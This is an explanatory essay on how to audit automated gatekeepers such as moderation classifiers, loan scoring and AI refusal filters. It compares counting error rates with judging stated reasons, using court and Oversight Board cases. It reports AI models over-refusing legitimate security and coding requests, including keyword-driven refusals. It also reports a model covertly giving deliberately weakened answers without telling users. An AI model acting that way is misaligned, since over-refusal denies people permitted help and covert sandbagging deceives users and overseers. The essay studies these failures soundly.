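# Counting decisions or judging reasons: how to audit automated gatekeepers

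## What automated gatekeepers decide and what an audit can check

An automated gatekeeper is a system that allows, blocks or forwards requests, posts or applications, with little or no human decision in each case. Social media companies use such systems to remove posts, lenders to score loan applications, and AI companies to decide which requests their models will answer. An auditor can check whether a gatekeeper decides well by counting decisions and errors over many cases, or by examining the reasons behind individual decisions. The two methods sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

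### A post, a loan and a request

In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a picture to Instagram showing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, under a Portuguese title about awareness of the disease. A classifier, a program that sorts content into categories, detected nudity and removed the post, although Facebook's rules allow uncovered nipples in posts about breast cancer awareness. Facebook restored the post in December, after the awareness campaign month was over, and the Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision later overturned the removal. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

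Earnest, an American student lender, used models to score loan applications. US law requires lenders to send rejected applicants a notice of the specific reasons. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a $2.5 million settlement, Earnest's employees chose those reasons from a drop-down menu and picked another reason when the real one was missing. Earnest denies the allegations.

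The third case is from 2026. The trade-press article *False Positives* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would not scan some source code for unused lines without first switching to an older model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says automated checks run on every request and describes the blocks as "intentionally broad".

### Two kinds of audit

A rate audit counts decisions or errors across many cases and compares the proportions. A reasons audit judges whether the reasons for individual decisions are sound.

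The Earnest case includes a finding of each kind. One of the lender's early models gave weight to the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, and the Massachusetts Attorney General alleges that this variable penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Nobody could detect such a disparity from a single application. The drop-down menu is a different problem, because the letters would be wrong even if approval rates were equal across groups.

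In the breast cancer case, Facebook wanted the Oversight Board to look at the outcome of enforcement and "not the method", and argued that there was nothing left to decide because the post was back up. The Board decided the case anyway, saying the user had a right to a reasoned decision. But it also recommended a rate audit, in which Facebook would continuously check a statistically representative sample of automated removals, and asked the company to publish the share of automated removals that human reviewers reverse.

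Each method needs material that may not exist. To count errors, an auditor needs ground truth, meaning the correct decision in each case, which depends on whose rule the auditor applies. In its documentation for the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic counts a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier "is not intended to block" it. Anthropic designed Fable's filters to stop a large fraction of biology questions that could serve good or bad ends. So if a filter blocks a virologist's harmless question, Anthropic may count the block as correct while the virologist counts it as an error.

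An auditor can judge a gatekeeper's reasons only if the gatekeeper gives them. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which OpenAI's older model GPT-4o gave no explanation, and found that 72% were identical. Newer models more often give reasons. Whether counting decisions or judging reasons, an auditor also has to know that a decision was made. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, at launch, the model gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Anthropic soon agreed to make those limits visible.

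### Outcome, soundness and faithfulness

An auditor reviewing a single decision can ask whether the outcome was right, whether the stated reason is sound, and whether that reason is faithful. A stated reason is sound if, taken at face value, it fits the facts and the rule and supports the decision, and faithful if it is the reason that produced the decision.

The decision on the breast cancer post was wrong, but the reason given for it was plausible. Instagram notified the user that the post broke its guidelines, the short version of which prohibited nudity, and five of the photographs did show uncovered nipples. The reason was probably also faithful, since Facebook had trained the classifier to detect nudity and it did. But the reason was unsound, because the rule had an exception and the automated system failed to recognize the words on the image that should have triggered that exception.

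A correct decision can rest on a wrong reason. In 2024 Meta removed an Instagram video in which a beautician prepares a 14-year-old girl for her wedding. People made this decision after several rounds of review. Meta believed its written rules did not ban support for child marriage, so it relied on the purpose of its human exploitation policy, which it calls the "spirit of the policy". The Oversight Board's *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage* decision upheld the removal but rejected the reason. The Board held that the video advertised a service that materially aided a child marriage, which the written rule against facilitating forced marriage already covered. Only Meta's internal escalation teams can invoke the spirit of the policy, so ordinary moderators who followed Meta's reasoning could not remove the next such video.

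Automated systems also reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) analyzed 10,734 reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer, and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of the correct answers, depending on the model. *R-Align* (2026) used a model to check the justifications other models gave when judging which of two responses was better. On one benchmark, the rate of correct verdicts with unsound justifications was 59% for one judge and 40% for another. These are small models, and none was acting as a gatekeeper, so the percentages do not carry over to a moderation system or a refusal filter. They are still a reason not to treat a correct answer as proof of good reasoning.

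A coherent explanation doesn't prove that an answer is correct either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam. Adding a misleading passage to the questions cut the share of correct answers from 62% to 49%, but the models' explanations stayed coherent.

Failures of faithfulness are harder to spot. Suppose a lender's model declines an applicant because of her college's default rate, but the menu of reasons has no entry for that, so an employee selects "insufficient credit history" instead. If her credit history is short and that is a ground for refusal, the stated reason is sound and the denial may even be correct, but the letter leads her to fix the wrong thing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. It warns that a plausible but unfaithful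 explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences, as when a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

### Counting errors: gatekeepers A and B

Suppose an AI service receives 1,000 requests, 50 harmful and 950 harmless. Gatekeepers A and B each refuse 50 requests, or 5%, so an auditor who counted only refusals would find no difference between them. But A refuses 45 of the harmful requests, and B refuses only 5.

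Three measures bring out the difference:

- False positive rate = harmless requests refused ÷ all harmless requests
- False negative rate = harmful requests allowed ÷ all harmful requests
- Precision = harmful requests refused ÷ all requests refused

| | Gatekeeper A | Gatekeeper B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 50/1,000 = 5% | 50/1,000 = 5% |
| False positive rate | 5/950 = 0.5% | 45/950 = 4.7% |
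| False negative rate | 5/50 = 10% | 45/50 = 90% |
| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 5/50 = 10% |

B is hardly worth having. Refusing 50 requests at random would stop 2.5 harmful ones on average, and B stops only twice that many. The service would decide 950 of the 1,000 requests correctly if it allowed everything, compared with 910 using B.

Precision is also easier to measure than the false negative rate. An auditor can measure precision by reviewing the refusals, which are all on file. Measuring the false negative rate requires searching the requests that the gatekeeper allowed, and A's five misses are among 950 of those. A random sample of 100 allowed requests would contain about 0.5 misses on average.

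Precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If they fell to 100 in 10,000 and A's two error rates stayed the same, A would stop 90 harmful requests and refuse about 52 harmless ones, and its precision would drop from 90% to 63%.

Some datasets can measure only one kind of error. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, collected 2,390 requests that students sent to AI models while defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models, all from 2024, refused or gave degraded help in 12.2% of cases. Because every request was legitimate, that figure is a false positive rate, and the data can't be used to measure false negatives.

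### Right so far: gatekeeper C

Gatekeeper C refuses the same 50 requests as A, but it does so by refusing any request that contains a word on a list, while A responds to what a request asks for. In these 1,000 requests, the listed words happen to appear in all 50 requests that A refuses and in no others. C therefore has the same false positive rate (0.5%), false negative rate (10%) and precision (90%) as A, so counting errors on these requests cannot distinguish the two.

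Then people who want harmful help learn which words to avoid, and students in a computer security course start sending homework questions full of them. Of the next 1,000 requests, 50 are again harmful, but only 10 of those contain a listed word. Forty harmless requests also contain one. C refuses these 50 requests, so its refusal rate is still 5%, but its false negative rate has risen from 10% to 80%, its false positive rate has risen from 0.5% to 4.2%, and its precision has fallen from 90% to 20%. These changes in wording need not affect A.

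*Model Science* (2025) calls this being right for the wrong reason and gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its trainer. A new rate audit would reveal C's failure if someone labeled the new requests, but by then C would have let 40 harmful ones through.

A reasons audit could find the fault earlier, but not just by reading the stated reasons. If each of C's refusals comes with a sentence saying that the request seeks help with a crime, that sentence is true 45 times out of 50, just as it would be for A. The auditor can expose C with a counterfactual test, changing only the feature named as the reason and checking whether the decision changes. If the auditor rewrites a request so that its purpose is innocent but keeps the listed word, C still refuses, so the purpose cannot have decided the case.

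Real gatekeepers fall somewhere between A and C. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless requests that eight small, openly available models tended to refuse, and replaced one word in each with a synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method marked as inert changed refusals by 2 points at most. They chose the words for their likely effect, so the results show how much a single word can change refusals, and an average word will change them much less.

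In the competition data, the models were responding to something broader than a word list. Campbell and colleagues found that the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the others, a pattern that resembles C's. But predictions of refusals from such words and from users' claims of authorization scored only 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.83. The models were evidently not responding to the purpose of the request, since every purpose in the set was legitimate.

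### Where the two approaches part

Much of the disagreement is about appeals. An auditor could use the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses, to estimate how often a gatekeeper errs. The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) decision concerned a drawing of police violence that a human reviewer had wrongly added to a bank of banned images. Meta's systems then automatically removed copies of it. Users appealed 215 removals and won 210 times. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers, but the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. The user in that case had lost on appeal. Meta kept the removal but cited a different rule, and later conceded that neither rule applied. All these removals involved one picture, so the high overturn rate was strong evidence that one entry was wrong. An overturn rate is much harder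 to interpret across thousands of unrelated posts, where users choose which decisions to contest.

The approaches also differ on whether anyone can establish that stated reasons are faithful. Researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process, so they use indirect tests, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Establishing faithfulness may be no easier for credit decisions. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) works through a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for generating the reasons in credit denial notices. It argues that the choice of a faithfulness test itself needs justifying, partly by what the law requires and what the notice is for.

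Even if the reasons are faithful and a reviewer reads them carefully, the review may not improve later decisions. An operator who expects a review might decide more carefully, or might only write better explanations for the same decisions. To find out which, an auditor has to compare decisions made with and without the review, scoring both against the same ground truth.

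## The case for counting decisions

Some faults can't be detected from a single decision. If a moderation system wrongly removes 2% of harmless posts in January and 4% in June, the June mistakes look just like the January ones. Unequal treatment can also be undetectable in individual decisions, as the alleged disparity in Earnest's early model was.

The other problem with judging reasons is volume. Eight social media platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons to a public EU database in the second half of 2025, according to Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*. A statement of reasons is the explanation EU law requires from a platform when it restricts content or an account. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take roughly 58,000 people working full time for six months.

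Checking a random sample takes far less work than checking every decision. An auditor who checks 1,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds 50 wrong can estimate the error rate at 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points. The margin is practically the same whether the platform made a million decisions or a billion. Somebody still has to judge each of the 1,000, so the estimate depends on individual judgments, but it covers all the platform's decisions, including those nobody read.

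Counts also let an auditor compare one year with the next, or one company with another, as long as everyone counts the same things in the same way, which companies often don't do.

### Douek's argument for looking upstream

In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek argues that reviewing individual decisions is the wrong way to oversee social media. Lawmakers and scholars, she writes, picture content moderation as a kind of court system, in which moderators apply rules to one post at a time and users who lose can appeal. This picture leads people to try to hold platforms to account by giving users more procedural rights. Douek calls the result "accountability theater". She argues that, at the speed and scale of online speech, moderation is more than a large number of individual rulings. The decisions that matter most come earlier and affect everything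 that follows, such as where to set a classifier's threshold or which images to put in a bank of banned ones.

The Colombian cartoon case fits her argument, since 210 successful appeals left the faulty entry in the image bank untouched.

Douek wants lawmakers to impose structural and procedural duties on how platforms make those earlier decisions, with continuous oversight in place of correction after the fact. Klonick writes in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* that Douek's proposal would have a new government agency supervise the least visible parts of moderation and develop more specific standards. A platform could publish excellent error rates every six months and still fall well short of this, because a regulator can't tell from the rates who chose the threshold or what alternatives they rejected.

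Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's, published her critical reply to Douek in the Harvard Law Review Forum in 2023. Much of it disputes Douek's account of earlier scholarship. Douek cited eight works for the "standard picture", including one by Klonick, who replies that none describes moderation so crudely. For an auditor, her more important objection is that individual decisions are part of the system, so anyone who takes a systems approach has to study them too. She also worries that presenting the two approaches as rivals will endanger procedural protections users have only recently won. She distrusts a government agency with power over online speech.

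The cartoon case also gives Klonick some support, because the alert those appeals triggered changed nothing until the Oversight Board took up one user's removal. Counting does little good if nobody has to act on the result. *Shifting the Content Moderation Paradigm* (Waldman, 2022) praised Douek's article but warned that a compliance regime, too, can turn into performative theater.

### Testing for unequal treatment

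The simplest disparity test compares how often a gatekeeper approves people from different groups. For example, a lender might approve 600 of 1,000 applications from group X and 210 of 500 from group Y.

- Approval rate for X = 600/1,000 = 60%
- Approval rate for Y = 210/500 = 42%
- Ratio = 42/60 = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence of adverse impact. This lender's ratio is below that threshold, and it would have had to approve 240 people from group Y, 30 more than it did, to reach 0.80.

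The rule is crude because a single decision can change the ratio a lot when groups are small. With 10 applicants in each group, six approvals against four give a ratio of 0.67, and one more approval in the second group raises it to 0.83. Auditors therefore also check whether a gap could be due to chance. The gap in the larger example is almost certainly not due to chance.

The four-fifths rule also works badly for gatekeepers that seldom refuse anyone. Suppose a moderation system leaves up 99% of posts in one dialect and 96% of posts in another. The ratio is 0.97, which easily passes, yet speakers of the second dialect lose posts four times as often. An auditor of such a system should compare the removal rates, 1% and 4%, as well as the approval rates.

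Even a large gap in a large sample does not show which decisions were wrong. The lender in the example turned down 290 people from group Y. Its own lending rule may have excluded all of them, or 30 or 100 of them may have been creditworthy, but the ratio is 0.70 in each case. A lender that approved 60% of each group by drawing lots would have a ratio of 1.0 while rejecting many people who would have repaid. To find the errors, an auditor needs ground truth, such as repayment records, and a lender has no such records for the people it turned away.

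Disparate-impact law covers neutral-looking practices that harm one group more than others, and it treats a gap in outcomes between groups as the start of a case. A lender could then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need that a less unequal practice could not reasonably meet as well.

### Disparate impact in US credit law

Federal credit regulation no longer allows that kind of case. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending. The regulation's "effects test" recognized disparate impact from 1977 and stayed largely unchanged until 2026, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. In April 2025 the White House directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulation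 and enforcement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, published its proposal to amend it, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2025), on November 13, 2025. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. The final rule, published on April 22, 2026, and effective July 21, deletes the effects test and states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The CFPB says the amendments clarify what the statute requires. It had also told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer uses disparate impact when supervising lenders or enforcing the law, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

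Opponents have challenged the rule in court. NCLC lists a suit in the District of Columbia that seeks to vacate it. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in Massachusetts. NCLC, which helps represent them, announced the suit in a press release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360 calls it the second suit in its headline, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

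Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* reports that many state laws, including New Jersey's, still allow disparate-impact claims. A lender with a ratio of 0.70 may therefore still face a claim under state law, though no longer under Regulation B. None of the rule's three main changes concerns the notice that tells applicants why they were rejected, so for now Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons but doesn't hold them liable for unintended unequal results.

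### The EU's counting exercise

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the largest attempt to oversee automated gatekeepers by counting their decisions. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, online services must publish reports on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Very large platforms (at least 45 million users in the EU) must report every six months and undergo an independent audit every year. Since September 2023 the Commission has also run the DSA Transparency Database, which collects platforms' statements of reasons.

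Early reports varied so much in format that readers could hardly compare them. The Commission required standard templates from July 1, 2025. Platforms published the first reports using them in February 2026 and another round in August.

Trujillo and colleagues examined the first round for the eight largest social media platforms. The templates ask for accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, and recall is the share of rule-breaking content that the system catches, or 100% minus the false negative rate. Five of the platforms reported these overall figures:

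| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Changing the measure can reverse a ranking. Snapchat has the lowest accuracy of the eight platforms but the second-highest recall, while Facebook reports perfect accuracy but misses nearly half of the content that breaks its rules.

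YouTube's seemingly contradictory figures are consistent if violations are rare. Under the standard definitions, they imply that about 1.1% of the content broke the rules. In a million items, there would be roughly 10,800 violations, and the system would catch 16 of them and wrongly flag two or three harmless items. A system that never flagged anything would also have scored 98.9% for accuracy. YouTube reported a recall of 99.96% for ads, so the low recall figure may reflect a different calculation rather than a system that barely works, but we can't tell which from the number alone.

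The templates also include these measures for each of the EU's 24 official languages, which would let an auditor check whether a system makes more mistakes in Maltese than in German. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

### From reasons to fields

The Transparency Database holds an entry for each decision, but those entries are hard to use for judging reasons. Platforms submit their reasons mostly as choices from fixed lists, which cover the type of content, the category of violation, whether software detected the post and whether software made the decision. The entries contain neither the post nor anything that would let a reader find it.

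An entry for the 2020 breast cancer post might accurately record an image, removal under the platform's nudity rules, automated detection and an automated decision. A researcher could count it among nudity removals, but could not tell from the entry that the post was about breast cancer and that the rules allowed it.

The fields are often uninformative even for counting. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (Shahi, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1.58 billion statements that the same eight platforms submitted for March to October 2024. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn never filled in any optional field. On average, platforms put 41% of recent statements in a catch-all category called "scope of platform service", which covers anything from age limits to banned goods to nudity. The share was 43% in the database's first 100 days. Some entries were plainly wrong, including about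 12,000 in which TikTok dated its action before the post went up.

These gaps made it hard for Shahi and colleagues to tell whether platforms changed their moderation around the 2024 European Parliament elections. They found almost no sign of a change, either because the platforms did nothing different or because the entries were too vague to reveal it. When TikTok suspended accounts en masse on May 10, the statements gave such a generic ground that nobody could tell whether the suspensions had anything to do with the election. The exception was LinkedIn, which in September labeled a batch of comments as election misinformation, a label specific enough to identify the episode.

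Platforms report automation particularly poorly, although the database has dedicated fields for it. X marked 99% of its recent statements in that study as fully manual. It also reported acting on the day of posting, and nearly all of the statements concerned synthetic media such as deepfakes, which people can't easily spot by hand at that speed. The problem persisted after the reforms. In the data for late 2025, Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated.

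The totals disagree as well. A platform's report and its database entries should contain the same number of actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules. For late 2025 the two compare as follows:

| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
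| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

X submitted almost nothing to the database for the first 56 days of the period. Trujillo and colleagues gave X's database entries the lowest possible score for quality and its report one of the highest. They suspect that separate teams produce the entries and the report.

*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) found similar mismatches in Instagram's earlier filings. Instagram's third report gave 18.0 million account terminations, more than the 12.6 million in the database. Its fourth gave 18.5 million, fewer than the database's 23.7 million. Different terms may explain part of the mismatch, because Instagram wrote of "terminations" in one place and "restrictions" in the other.

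Comparisons over time were also unreliable. Instagram's reported content removals fell from 76.3 million in its first report to 6.8 million in its fourth, without an explanation. A reader can't tell whether users behaved better, Instagram became more lenient or the counting method changed. Sekwenz and colleagues also note that Instagram reported an "automation overturn rate" of 8.4%, while TikTok reported an "error rate" of 1.4%. An overturn rate depends on which users appeal, so these figures don't show that TikTok's system was more accurate.

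The common templates came later and should fix some of this, but they have not yet made the DSA's numbers reliable enough to rank platforms by how well they moderate.

### What the auditors checked

Independent audits are supposed to catch such problems. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the first 19 audit reports, published in late 2024. Platforms choose and pay their auditors, subject to independence rules. Ernst & Young carried out nine of the 19 audits. Auditors gave a verdict on each legal duty. To assess the transparency duties, most read documents, interviewed staff and compared samples from the platforms' published reports with internal data.

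The audits found errors. Auditors of the online retailer Zalando reran its methods on its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published. LinkedIn's auditors could not reach a conclusion on its basic report because the company had no documented list of the systems that produced it. Only Wikipedia's audit contained no substantive remarks or exceptions.

Seventeen of the services had to submit statements of reasons to the database. Ten passed, five fell short, and the auditors gave no verdict on Facebook and Instagram because the Commission was already investigating them. The faults Zornetta describes are missing, late and incomplete submissions. YouTube, for instance, sent 14% of its statements later than its own four-day benchmark. This kind of check would not catch a statement that was complete and on time but wrong about the post.

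Few auditors compared the reports with the database, either. X's auditor approved its database submissions even though X had reported 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms and none of its statements in the database mentioned automation. Zornetta concludes that the auditor apparently checked whether X submitted statements, but not whether they were accurate or complete. Researchers had found the mismatch using public data.

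### When a rate becomes a target

Critics of published rates object that people try to improve the number instead of the thing it measures, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The lender in the earlier example could raise its ratio from 0.70 to 0.80 by approving 30 more people from group Y, or by rejecting 75 more people from group X, which helps nobody. A platform could lower its overturn rate by making appeals harder to file, or raise its accuracy by running its classifier over more content that obviously doesn't violate its rules. An operator that grades its own decisions can grade them more leniently, a risk with the accuracy rate that the US Board of Veterans' Appeals reported for its own rulings.

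The objection is strong against any single rate but weaker against two rates that conflict. If YouTube flagged nothing, its accuracy would stay at 98.9% but its recall would drop to zero. If it flagged everything, its recall would be perfect but its precision would fall to about 1%. Simply becoming stricter or more lenient improves either the false positive rate or the false negative rate but worsens the other, so an operator that has to publish both can't hide the tradeoff.

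The operator could still tamper with the sample or the labels. Error rates are harder to manipulate if an outsider draws the sample after the decisions are final, includes cases that the gatekeeper allowed, and has its own people judge which decisions were right. To catch rare misses, the auditor can add test cases with known answers to the ordinary traffic. The operator may learn to recognize these cases, so the auditor has to keep replacing them.

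Totals that must agree across separate records are also harder to fake than a single total. Trujillo and colleagues and Sekwenz and colleagues both found mismatches by comparing public files. Regulators could run the same comparison automatically every six months, but it would only test the bookkeeping, since a platform can record a wrongful removal correctly in both records.

Researchers need the posts to measure errors, but the database leaves them out. According to the European Commission, the DSA allows researchers vetted by national authorities to apply for platforms' internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. If that access covered removed posts and posts the platform left up, researchers could draw their own samples and calculate both error rates without relying on the platform's labels.

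## The case for judging reasons: how courts review decisions

Even a researcher who has every removed post can calculate an error rate only if people agree on which removals were mistakes. Sometimes they do, as with the breast cancer photographs, which Facebook's own rules allowed. But people may disagree about whether a drawing of a politician on a gallows is a threat or satire. If ten careful reviewers split six to four, an auditor who scores the platform against the majority is mostly measuring how often it agrees with those six people.

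A reviewer can still ask whether the moderator read the caption, knew that the rules make an exception for satire, and gave a reason that connects the facts to the removal. Courts have reviewed government agencies this way for decades, because legislatures hand agencies many decisions that have no single right answer. The courts' rules don't bind private platforms, lenders or AI companies, but they show how to judge a decision without making it again.

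### Reasons given at the time

American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it decided. The rule comes from a dispute over shares in a utility holding company, Federal Water Service Corporation. Between 1937 and 1940 its managers bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering plans to reorganize the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that the final plan would have turned into stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The SEC conceded that they had bought openly and at a fair price. But it approved the plan only on condition that they give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, because it believed that court precedents barred people in their position from trading.

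In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the precedents did not support the SEC's order. The SEC's lawyers offered a better argument, that managers control the timing of a reorganization and that the SEC's long experience with such cases justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the SEC could act against abuses of this kind, but it refused to uphold the order on this argument because the SEC had not relied on it when making its decision.

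Appeals courts treat trial judges differently. If a trial judge reaches the right result for the wrong reason, the appeals court affirms, since sending the case back would only produce the same ruling. An appeals court has the power to work out the correct legal ground itself, but Congress had asked the SEC to decide what was fair to investors, so a court that filled in the SEC's reason would be making the SEC's policy. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating* explains that the rule therefore applies where an agency has to use its judgment, but not where the law compels the result. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts also regularly uphold federal laws on grounds other than the ones Congress stated.

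### The airbag decision

A court also has to decide whether the reasons are good enough. American judges still use the tests Justice White set out in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983), after insurers challenged the repeal of a car safety rule.

In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to equip new cars, in stages, with devices that protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and it expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 manufacturers were planning automatic belts for about 99% of cars, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them off permanently. NHTSA decided it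 could no longer count on the rule to bring much benefit for its cost of about $1 billion, and repealed it.

White wrote that judges may not substitute their own judgment for an agency's, but that the agency must examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts and its choice. A decision normally fails if the agency:

- relied on factors that Congress did not want it to consider
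- ignored an important aspect of the problem altogether
- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had
- gave an explanation too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion

The repeal failed the second test. NHTSA had evidence against detachable belts but still considered airbags effective. The obvious response was to require airbags, yet NHTSA did not mention that option in its explanation. Lawyers defending the repeal raised several objections to an airbags-only rule before the Court, including the difficulty of installing airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. The Court refused to consider these objections because NHTSA had not raised them when it repealed the rule. All nine justices agreed on this part.

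The justices split five to four over detachable automatic belts. NHTSA said it could not reliably predict that these belts would raise seat belt use by even 5 percentage points. In surveys, drivers who already had automatic belts used them more than twice as often as other drivers used ordinary ones. NHTSA replied that these drivers were not typical, and that their cars had a device to stop the engine from starting while the belt was unfastened. The Court left that judgment to NHTSA but faulted its explanation for ignoring inertia. Drivers have to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it, so inertia should increase use. NHTSA's own studies had found inertia important. The four dissenters thought the explanation was adequate, though "by no means a model".

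Judging reasons therefore doesn't eliminate disagreement. But the justices who disagreed about a weak argument all agreed when there was no argument. Reviewers of moderation decisions would probably also agree more often on whether a moderator considered an exception than on how well the moderator considered it.

### A sound reason that wasn't the real one

In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. The Census Bureau recommended using existing government records instead, and estimating citizenship for the 35 million people those records would miss. Asking the question would reduce that number to 13.8 million, but some people would answer wrongly. The Bureau also predicted that response rates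 among noncitizen households would fall by 5.1%.

Nobody could say which method would produce better data. The Bureau had not yet built its statistical model, and it told Ross that it would probably never have an adequate "truth deck" (its term for ground truth) to check the model against. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) that the choice was therefore Ross's to make. He had considered the evidence, weighed the risks and explained his decision, and the Court would not ask whether it was the best one.

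A different majority then sent the decision back because the reason Ross gave was not the real one. Ross had begun working on the question about a week after taking office, and there was no sign in the record that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director, who didn't know why Ross wanted the question, saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". He approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office without success. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. The department's letter requesting the question drew heavily on contributions from Commerce, and the department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data. The majority concluded that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived".

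Ross's reason was sound, in other words, but it was not faithful. Only Chief Justice Roberts was in the majority on both points.

Courts seldom look for this kind of fault. They don't reject a decision merely because the official also had unstated reasons, and they normally examine an official's thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. Here the judges had more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely for pretext, and that opponents of any policy could easily allege it. Justice Alito, quoted in WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*, denied that courts have authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his real reasons". The majority answered that agencies have to give reasons so that courts and the public can scrutinize them, which is pointless if the reasons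 are invented. That seems right, although the evidence needed to prove that reasons were invented will rarely be available.

### How wrong a decision must be

A standard of review is how wrong a decision must be before a reviewer may set it aside. The Supreme Court of Canada reorganized its standards in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019). Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994. He didn't know that his parents were Russian agents living under false names. People born in Canada are normally citizens, but the law makes an exception for the children of diplomats and of any "other representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". In 2014 an official canceled Vavilov's certificate of citizenship because his parents had been working for Russia.

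The Court held that judges should presume that the standard of review is reasonableness, even when reviewing an official's interpretation of a statute. They start from the official's reasons instead of working out their own answer and comparing the decision with it. They look at both the reasoning and the outcome, and ask whether the decision is justified, transparent and intelligible, according to Law Times' *Rule of law requires correctness standard for constitutional questions*. For constitutional questions and some others, judges apply the stricter standard of correctness and give their own answer.

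Vavilov won even under the more lenient standard. The majority found it unreasonable to apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities. According to a plain-language summary from the Supreme Court of Canada, two of the nine judges thought the majority's approach made it too easy for judges to replace experts' decisions with their own.

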